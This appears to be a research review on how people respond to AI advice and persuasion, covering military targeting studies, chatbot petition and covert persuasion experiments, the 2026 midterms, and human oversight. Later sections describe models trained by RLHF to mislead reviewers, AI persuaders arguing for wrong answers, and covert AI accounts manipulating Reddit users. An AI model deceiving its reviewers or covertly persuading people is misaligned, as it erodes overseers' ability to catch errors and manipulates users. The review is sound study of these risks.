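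The cadets also responded more than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested, while the public's rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving a tested system more weight is reasonable, and Kahn and colleagues present this as a sign of good calibration. However, the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its actual accuracy. Responding to claims about testing protects people well only if the claims are true, so a supplier that exaggerated its tests might mislead cadets more than the public.

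### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest study of people in uniform. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a realistic copy of a system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Critics of military AI usually fear that personnel will rely on it too much.

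*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

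Comparing how people respond to human and AI advice tests algorithm aversion well, but automation bias less well. If soldiers approved 80% of strikes when human officers recommended them and 70% of the same strikes when an AI did, they would be averse to the AI, but they might still be approving far too many strikes in both cases.

For the same reason, we can't assume that the additional information improved decisions. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging. But the clearest result is that people became as willing to act on the AI's recommendations as on a human's, and that is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations are about as good.

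These results may also not describe real targeting well, because experiments on individual judgement can't capture the effect of commanders' orders. Kahn and colleagues think that the way Israel used Lavender, an AI system, in Gaza reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They think early news reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike were probably wrong. If commanders tell soldiers to approve everything above a certain score, a soldier who does so is following orders, and we can't tell from his approvals how much he trusts the machine.

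Even soldiers who distrust an AI may carry out more strikes because of it. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If soldiers approved every target from the human process but only one in ten from the AI system, the AI system would still lead to about 18 times as many strikes.

### Senior officers and security experts

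The evidence on more senior people is mostly about attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. Non-lethal purposes, greater precision, some human control and international oversight each increased officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

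Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The survey does show that officers have conditions for trusting AI, but they were judging descriptions at leisure. Many people who say they would insist on human control might still accept a plausible recommendation at the end of a long night, and an attitude survey can't measure whether they would.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how US national security practitioners respond to AI in a crisis. According to the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected the practitioners' decisions. In one case, participants were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. This suggests that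 security professionals are less forgiving of machines than of people for the same mistake, although the result isn't about advice. If they apply the same standard to an AI adviser, they could lose trust in it after a single visible error.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The participants were experts on technology and the region, not serving officials. When the organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences, they immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand the reasons for its recommendations before they could have any confidence in it, and wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room.

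The assistant could explain the possible effects of its proposals, but its users also wanted to know how it worked. Lupia and McCubbins would expect this of people who must judge whether a source is knowledgeable before they believe it. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions in a crisis because officials would spend time questioning it.

However, one participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and the group recognised that people might hesitate to contradict it. The exercise had no comparison group and nobody had to act on the advice, so it is more useful for showing what experts might ask of an AI than for predicting whether they would follow its advice.

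People may also ignore an AI. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded participants' choices about using lethal force in realistic simulations. Its findings suggest that people working with an AI don't always take its data into account. If that is common, an AI system could lack both the benefits promised by its makers and the dangers feared by its critics, at least in decisions where soldiers have strong views of their own.

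### Why people over-rely in some settings and resist in others

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from when people saw the advice. In the aircraft task, people answered before seeing the advice and then decided whether to change their answer, while the caseworkers saw the chatbot's suggestion alongside the question. People who have already committed to an answer tend to defend it, so the aircraft task may make people look more independent than they would be if the advice came first. Most workplace software shows its recommendation immediately, as in the caseworker experiment. None of the researchers varied the order, so we don't know how much it matters.

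Whether people can check the advice probably matters more than whether they are soldiers or caseworkers. People mostly rejected bad advice in the easier aircraft rounds, where a guide showed what to look for, and in the Dutch experiments, where they had other evidence that contradicted the algorithm. The caseworkers had only their memory of a complicated set of rules, and a confident suggestion often changed their minds even when they probably knew the answer.

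Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about AI, since the Israeli personnel were especially reluctant when many civilians might be harmed. But soldiers also have an option that caseworkers lack. A soldier who doubts a recommendation can decline to approve the strike, which will often seem like the safer choice, while a caseworker still has to give the client an answer. The same soldier might behave differently if the AI warned of an incoming missile, because ignoring the warning could be fatal. Algorithm aversion in targeting may therefore be partly a reluctance to kill people on evidence that the soldier doesn't understand.

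Real emergencies also leave less time to think. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on decision aids. Militaries often use AI to save time. In the war against Iran, the US military reportedly used an AI system to give commanders information in minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days. Soldiers who resist an AI's advice in a survey might rely on it more under time pressure.

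According to the same paper, people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. This gives some hope for judges and elected officials, who work in public. Most participants in the experiments on AI advice faced no consequences if they were wrong. But accountability could also increase automation bias in a junior official, who may find it easier to defend a mistake if the software made it too.

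Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, and people who knew more about AI used it better in the nine-country study. However, none of the researchers randomly assigned anyone to receive training. Experience with food benefits didn't protect the caseworkers from bad advice, and even years of it won't teach someone when a chatbot tends to be wrong. To learn that, people need to find out which of its answers were mistaken.

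Whether people trust a technology too much or too little may also change as they get used to it. Horowitz argues that users tend to expect too much of a new technology and overlook its errors. As it improves, they may trust it less than it deserves, often because it disappointed them earlier. If he is right, a result from 2022 or 2025 may not hold for the same profession a few years later, and officials who used an unreliable system may continue to distrust the better one that replaces it.

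Participants in the Israeli experiments relied more on AI when it gave reasons, and the experts in the Taiwan exercise asked for reasons. As in the earlier Bayesian example, reasons help most when people can check them. A soldier can look for weaknesses in the reports behind a recommendation, but can check little in a general description of the system's reasoning. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

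An explanation should therefore make people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether exact quotations from policy documents make caseworkers more accurate. A quotation could show a caseworker that a suggestion is wrong, but only if she has the time and motivation to read it.

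## From survey effects to actions and everyday chatbot use

The caseworkers and cadets at least had to choose an answer. Most experiments on political persuasion measure only opinions, and participants are paid to have a conversation that few would seek out. Newer studies address these weaknesses by recording what people do after talking to a chatbot, or by following people who use one for weeks.

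### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes about one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. They could then sign it by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

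Persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with chats about a neutral topic. They also raised donations, though by small amounts. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation an average of 8p more from their bonus. In the second, the share who chose to direct 25p to it was 6.1 percentage points higher. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the chatbot's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

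These results show that chatbots can change behaviour as well as opinions. The researchers then asked whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. In the first experiment, they combined five models with three kinds of instructions to make 15 versions of the chatbot. For each version, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it, then checked whether the two rose together. They did the same in the second experiment with eight persuasive strategies.

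| Correlation across versions of the chatbot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| How much people said they learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| How much people said they learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The first row compares chatbots rather than people. How far a chatbot moved opinions didn't help predict how many signatures it would get, but a person who likes a petition may still be more likely to sign it.

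The correlations are very uncertain, though, because there were so few versions. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. Each version in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so chance would typically move its signing rate by about two percentage points, which could hide a real pattern.

The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to give information on the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by about the same amount as the other instructions (12 points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst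 for getting signatures.

The other strategies included making people feel empathy or outrage, asking them to imagine regretting not acting, and helping them plan when and how to act. Signing rose by 16.2 points with information, 21.2 with planning and 23.7 with all the strategies combined. These gaps are fairly small for such different strategies. Much of the effect may have come from spending seven minutes on a cause just before being asked to sign. No group had a balanced conversation about the petition, so we can't tell how many signatures that time alone would have produced.

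The researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. This makes sense because supporters don't need more reasons to agree but may not have got round to signing. Political campaigns similarly distinguish between winning over opponents and getting their own voters to turn out.

### What this means for opinion surveys

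The petition results weaken claims about which methods of persuasion work best, but not the basic claim that chatbots can influence people. The British study of 707 issues found that facts were the most effective strategy, but a campaign that wants its supporters to act might do better by helping them make a plan. A company that tested its models only for opinion change could miss one that was unusually good at mobilising people who already agreed.

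Some comparisons do hold for behaviour as well as opinions. AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers did, and it also raised more money for charity. Because only some comparisons carry over, each needs its own test on behaviour, and researchers have run very few.

None of the petitions was for a clearly right-wing cause. Signing one takes a minute or two, whereas voting happens later and in private, when much of a conversation's effect on opinion may have faded. Participants were also paid to listen, as in the earlier experiments.

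### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people aren't assigned a topic. Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

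| | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, these effects would be about 1 and 11 points. The 11-point effect is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their British study, so the participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

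The covert effect might be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would be uncertain by about 0.085 standard deviations either way. Even at the top of that range, eight weeks of covert persuasion would have an effect of about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The most likely reason for the difference is that fewer people encountered the persuasive arguments, since most people don't spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. If one participant in ten raised the subject and those people moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over the whole group would be 0.034. The same average could also arise if everyone heard the arguments and hardly moved, but in the first case the chatbot would still be highly persuasive to people who care enough about a policy to ask about it.

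Attention probably matters too. Users can easily skip a remark about a policy in an answer about something else, but someone in a conversation about that policy has to read the arguments to reply. This would fit Simon's view that getting attention is the hard part.

Secrecy alone is a less convincing explanation, because the petition chatbots also hid their purpose and still had large effects in conversations that were entirely about the cause. But a chatbot that has to stay unnoticed for eight weeks may argue more gently than one with seven minutes to get a signature. Researchers could separate the effects of exposure and gentleness by putting the covert arguments into a single conversation about the policy.

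The timing may also have favoured the open conversation, if participants answered the final survey soon after it. In earlier experiments, about a third of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. A third of 0.36 is 0.12, more than three times the covert effect, so fading alone probably can't explain the gap.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for users to bring up politics, but a chatbot could also bring it up itself, as campaigns do when they text voters. The experiment covered economic policy, and people may talk to chatbots more often about their health, or about the candidates just before an election.

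### Users who ask for help

A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has already given it her attention. A minister's aide who uses one all day to draft documents about a single policy is exposed to it even more. We can't tell from the eight-week experiment how much a biased chatbot would sway either of them.

Some evidence comes from professionals who use AI in their work. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes an experiment by Anthropic with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming and data analysis, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include. Each choice had two reasonable options.

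For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence pointed to the other one. The analysts didn't know any of this.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, the coin toss would have produced a match about half the time. We would expect this result if the agent had determined 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently. Analysts who started with a view switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

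Many analysts seem not to have realised how much they relied on the agent. About 77% used its arguments in at least one of their written explanations, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, yet it had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

The agent had less effect on the final question of whether to expand the programme. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts supported it, compared with 36% when the agent didn't. With only 50 people, that difference could easily be due to chance. By then, the analysts had results they could compare with a set threshold. But the agent's earlier advice about methods could have changed those results, so an analyst might have resisted its opinion about the programme while relying on numbers its advice had influenced.

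The researchers had made the agents favour one option more strongly than they normally would, so ordinary use should produce a smaller effect. Following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. The danger is greater when many analysts use the same model, because its preferences could then shift a whole field in one direction.

Ordinary users don't seem to question chatbots much either. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, a news report in Arabic, describes a Rutgers University analysis of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 people in the United States. Users objected to an answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. These low rates don't show that users believed everything they read, because many of the questions may have had uncontroversial answers and some users probably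 checked elsewhere. The sample may also not represent American users in general.

### Slant in ordinary summaries

A chatbot can influence people even when nobody has told it to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

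Participants read either text from Wikipedia or summaries by GPT-4o. For some summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, and it used its default style. For the others, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
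|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions by 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 2.5 points out of 100. This effect is small, but the texts were short and not meant to persuade anyone. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to use a liberal framing for a wide range of similar events, even when it was not told to write as a historian.

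The evidence for the default effect is not very strong. The researchers found no significant effect of the default summaries when they looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, and their further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. Yet the overall average moved, which shouldn't happen if none of the groups did. The groups may have been too small to detect a slight shift, or the overall result may be partly luck. The liberal framing had clearer effects, moving readers of every ideology, while the conservative framing mainly moved conservatives.

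The experiment also can't show which text was slanted, because it measures only the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia. If Wikipedia leans left, GPT-4o leans further left, but if Wikipedia leans right, GPT-4o may be balanced. Either way, people who learn history from a chatbot could end up with slightly different opinions from people who read an encyclopedia.

AI summaries can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tests web browsers with built-in AI and finds that their summaries are mostly less politically biased than the original articles. But some summaries of neutral articles introduced slant. Of the neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% got left-leaning summaries and 3% right-leaning ones, and on abortion the figures were 10% and 4%. Summaries also sometimes leaned the same way as the outlet. Among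 neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. These figures don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

AI can introduce a slant into people's own writing too. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which language models from several companies rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models tended to shift posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when told to keep the original meaning. In simulations based on real networks from X and Facebook, these small changes gradually shifted opinion across whole communities. But the researchers didn't observe this in real users, and the result of such a simulation depends on how easily the simulated users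 change their minds.

The same researchers recreated a feature on X in which the AI model Grok explains a post. Grok's explanations were more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. By removing X's instructions one at a time, the researchers traced the difference to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". That instruction doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have expected this effect.

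### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of AI persuasion outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots worked from campaign-approved material, recorded what voters cared about, and sometimes tried to change their minds. One of the candidates, Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but thought it could help voters feel heard.

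CBS News reports that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Most of those conversations probably don't change a vote. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about one person in 25 changed how they said they would vote, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, a hypothetical 50,000 conversations would change about 2,000 intended votes. Even that is probably too high, since the chatbots tried to change minds only in some cases, and people don't always vote as they intend. If the 2,000 votes were spread over many races, they would be impossible to see in the results, but they could decide a single very close race.

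Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which counted nearly 300 AI ads and more than $187 million spent promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the ads. One ad showed the Democratic candidate James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Democrats still won in a landslide, and Talarico won in Texas.

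Talarico might have won by more without the advertisement, so his victory doesn't show that it failed. The result was in line with many polls, but that doesn't rule out an effect either, because people who had already changed their minds would have told the pollsters. Researchers and strategists did find that many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made them seem manipulative. But a fake video is very different from a conversation full of arguments, so even if the advertisement failed, we would learn little about chatbots from it.

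Foreign campaigns seem to have struggled to reach voters. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. An operation like this could use a highly persuasive model and still change no votes, because its posts wouldn't reach many voters.

### Why AI persuasion is hard to find

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuades better than expert humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, we should see it working in the real world. He finds no evidence that it is, and concludes that persuasion in a study doesn't translate into real-world persuasion.

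Successful persuasion may go undetected. In a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months without anyone noticing, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Users gave these comments 137 "deltas", which mark comments that changed someone's view. Moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers contacted them after it had ended, so it might otherwise have remained secret.

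The Reddit experiment is also a partial counterexample to Tadepalli's claim, because nobody paid these users to talk to a chatbot and they didn't know they were doing so. But people on that forum ask for opposing arguments, so getting their attention wasn't an obstacle. Secrecy could explain why we haven't caught a particular campaign, but it isn't evidence that one exists. If hidden persuasion were changing opinions on a large scale, we would expect unexplained movement in polls or votes, and there was no obvious sign of that in the midterms.

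A second reply is that campaigns have only just begun to use chatbots. The paper on champion debaters came out in June 2026, less than five months before the midterms, and CBS News describes AI texting as experimental. Inexperience explains the current lack of evidence better than secrecy does, but that explanation will no longer hold if campaigns use chatbots widely in 2028 and controlled tests still find no effect.

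The third reply is that small effects add up. If a chatbot with 700 million users covertly moved one person in a hundred on some policy, it would change 7 million minds. But the one-point effect in the eight-week experiment is uncertain, and it came from a chatbot that argued against each person's own view. If a company's chatbot did this with all its users, it would push the two sides in opposite directions, and much of the effect would cancel out. To change the balance of opinion, the chatbot would have to favour the same side with everyone. An unintended slant in default summaries could do that, although competing chatbots with different slants would offset some of it.

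Tadepalli is probably right that AI hasn't yet changed many votes, but that doesn't mean its success in experiments is an illusion. In the eight-week experiment, one open conversation had a strong effect, while covert arguments over the whole period had almost none. We would expect this if the main obstacle is getting people to listen. Tadepalli also thinks the gap between experiments and the real world could help us predict whether AI will be good at other tasks that are hard to grade, such as research. If the main obstacle is getting people to listen, the gap is weak evidence about that, because an AI doesn't need the public's attention to do research.

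Campaigns could settle part of this argument by randomly choosing which voters on a list receive texts from a chatbot, then using public records to check who voted and a separate survey to ask whom they supported. The comparison should include everyone on the list, even those who ignored the texts, because otherwise it would again measure how well chatbots persuade people who have already agreed to talk.

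## People who must judge AI answers they cannot check

Voters can ignore a chatbot, but people whose job is to check AI work have to read it. In human oversight, people check an AI system's outputs and can approve, correct or reject them, which works only if they notice mistakes. That is fairly easy when they can look up the answer or work it out. When that would take too long or they don't know the subject, they have to judge an answer partly by how convincing it is. Good writing can make a wrong answer convincing, which may be partly why the caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions about food benefits. If a model becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, reviewers could therefore approve more of its mistakes.

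### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can resist a persuader who is sometimes wrong. The researchers recruited 888 people online to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Quiz-takers answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers.

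A fifth of the quiz-takers worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

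| Persuader | Argued for | Quiz-takers who chose that answer | Quiz-takers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |

(When a persuader argues for the right answer, following the persuader should be the same as being correct. The two figures may differ because of the forecasts, since nobody could know the outcomes during the quiz.)

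Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Because the quiz had correct answers, the results also show whether listening helped people, which an opinion survey can't do. People who worked alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so Claude didn't cause all of the 45.7% of wrong choices. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, so people lost about one in five of the correct answers they would have given alone. Its arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 points, correcting about two in five of their mistakes. People could therefore resist misleading arguments to some extent, and Claude was more likely to change someone's mind when they were wrong than when they were right.

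But most people were right to begin with, so Claude had more chances to talk people out of correct answers than to correct their mistakes. On these figures, it would have to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time to improve accuracy overall. In the experiment it did so about half the time. Accuracy averaged about 69% with Claude, compared with 70% with the less persuasive human persuaders and 70% for people working alone. A difference that small could be due to chance.

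Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz-takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They had followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. People who had the same experience with a human persuader didn't become more sceptical.

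This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that students didn't learn to distrust a bad adviser unless they saw the correct answers. The difference may be that the quiz-takers knew more. The students got only about half of their questions right when they worked alone, while the quiz-takers got 70% right and so had more chances to catch their adviser in a mistake. A reviewer might similarly estimate a system's reliability from the few answers she can check, but this works only if the system is about as reliable on the questions she can't check, which are often harder.

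The reasons Claude was convincing are less clear. It wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for humans, but length didn't clearly explain its lead once Liu, Salvi and colleagues took other features into account. Words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", were more clearly linked to success. However, in a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used such words even more and was less persuasive than Claude, though DeepSeek still lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, but a reviewer can't tell from flattery or certainty whether an answer is right.

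### Training models on human approval

Companies often improve chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training teaches the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound right, this training may teach the chatbot to produce convincing answers, even when they are wrong.

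Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who could program, and asked them to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements, and had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

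| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Reviewers' judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model made for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. On one version of the reading task, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They had the passages, but these were around 4,000 words long, which most people can't read in three minutes.

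Before the training, the reading model sometimes produced arguments that began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to follow, so reviewers relied on running a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. Reviewers worked at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

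These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the researchers made errors in training the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passages at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

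When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy on the reading task from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with general chatbot ratings and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. The programming task had a milder form of the same flaw, since the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The original experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It still shows that reviewers with too little time can become much worse at spotting mistakes when a model's arguments improve but its answers don't. The error in the code left the reward model without the full passage, in much the same position as a reviewer who can't check an answer. Training against this judge produced better arguments for wrong answers, while training with the full text produced more right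 answers. But the newer model didn't learn to mislead even with the shortened passages, so a poorly informed judge doesn't always have this effect.

### Why approval rates can mislead

A rise in approval can hide a fall in quality. In an invented example, an AI system produces 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After an update, the system is no more accurate, but its mistakes are more convincing, and reviewers now approve 50% of the wrong ones.

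| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54 | 12 | 66 | 18% |
| After the update | 54 | 20 | 74 | 27% |

More than a quarter of the approved answers people rely on are now wrong, up from 18%. A manager who looked only at the approval rate would think the system had improved, because that rate rose from 66% to 74%. The system would have to produce about 71 correct answers, up from 60, to bring the share of approved answers that are wrong back to 18%.

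In the earlier Bayesian model, a reviewer's approval became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Before the update, reviewers were three times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, so their approval tripled the odds that an answer was correct. Afterwards, it multiplied the odds by only 1.8. If reviewers were equally likely to approve correct and wrong answers, their approval would provide no evidence of correctness, however carefully they read.

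To notice this, the manager needs to know how often reviewers approve wrong answers. She could find out by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of approved answers, or by mixing in answers she knows are wrong.

### Two models on opposite sides

Another approach is to have a second model argue against the first. In what oversight researchers call "debate", two AI systems defend different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can question the system.

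In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used human judges to compare the two. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the judges couldn't. Debates lasted three rounds, with transcripts of up to 900 words. The systems could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

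Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from one advocate, and 60% with no help. In earlier research, people who had read the stories got 89% of similar questions right. Letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't make them more accurate.

The single advocate argued for the right answer half the time, so the 78% combines cases where the advocate was right, in which judges did well, with cases where it was wrong, in which they did much worse. Judges most often made mistakes because they failed to get the advocate to reveal the important quotations.

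Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. The judges in this part of the study, which were AI models, reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single advocate was more persuasive. People might not respond the same way. The closest human evidence on single advocates is the quiz, where the more persuasive adviser left people no more accurate on average.

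### How an opponent can help

Suppose a planning officer must decide whether a 300-page flood report supports building on a field, but has no time to read it. A chatbot argues that it does and quotes the report's statement that the field hasn't flooded since 1950. She checks that the quotation is genuine. But she can't easily ask about evidence she doesn't know exists, so she can't tell a strong case from a selective one.

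A second chatbot, which has read the same report, argues the other side and quotes a later page, according to which work on the river in 2015 raised the risk. The first chatbot replies that a new barrier solves the problem, and the second points out that the report doesn't mention one. The officer still hasn't read the report, but her task is easier because she can compare how each side deals with the other's best evidence instead of guessing what is missing.

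This may also explain why greater persuasive skill can have opposite effects in a debate and with a single advocate. People already tend to believe a single advocate who is right, so more skill adds little then and much more when the advocate is wrong. In the quiz, Claude's lead over humans was about 3 points when it argued for the right answer and 10 when it argued for the wrong one. In a debate, both sides become more skilful, but if the report does show that the field is unsafe, the chatbot arguing for that conclusion has more evidence to find and fewer awkward facts to explain away.

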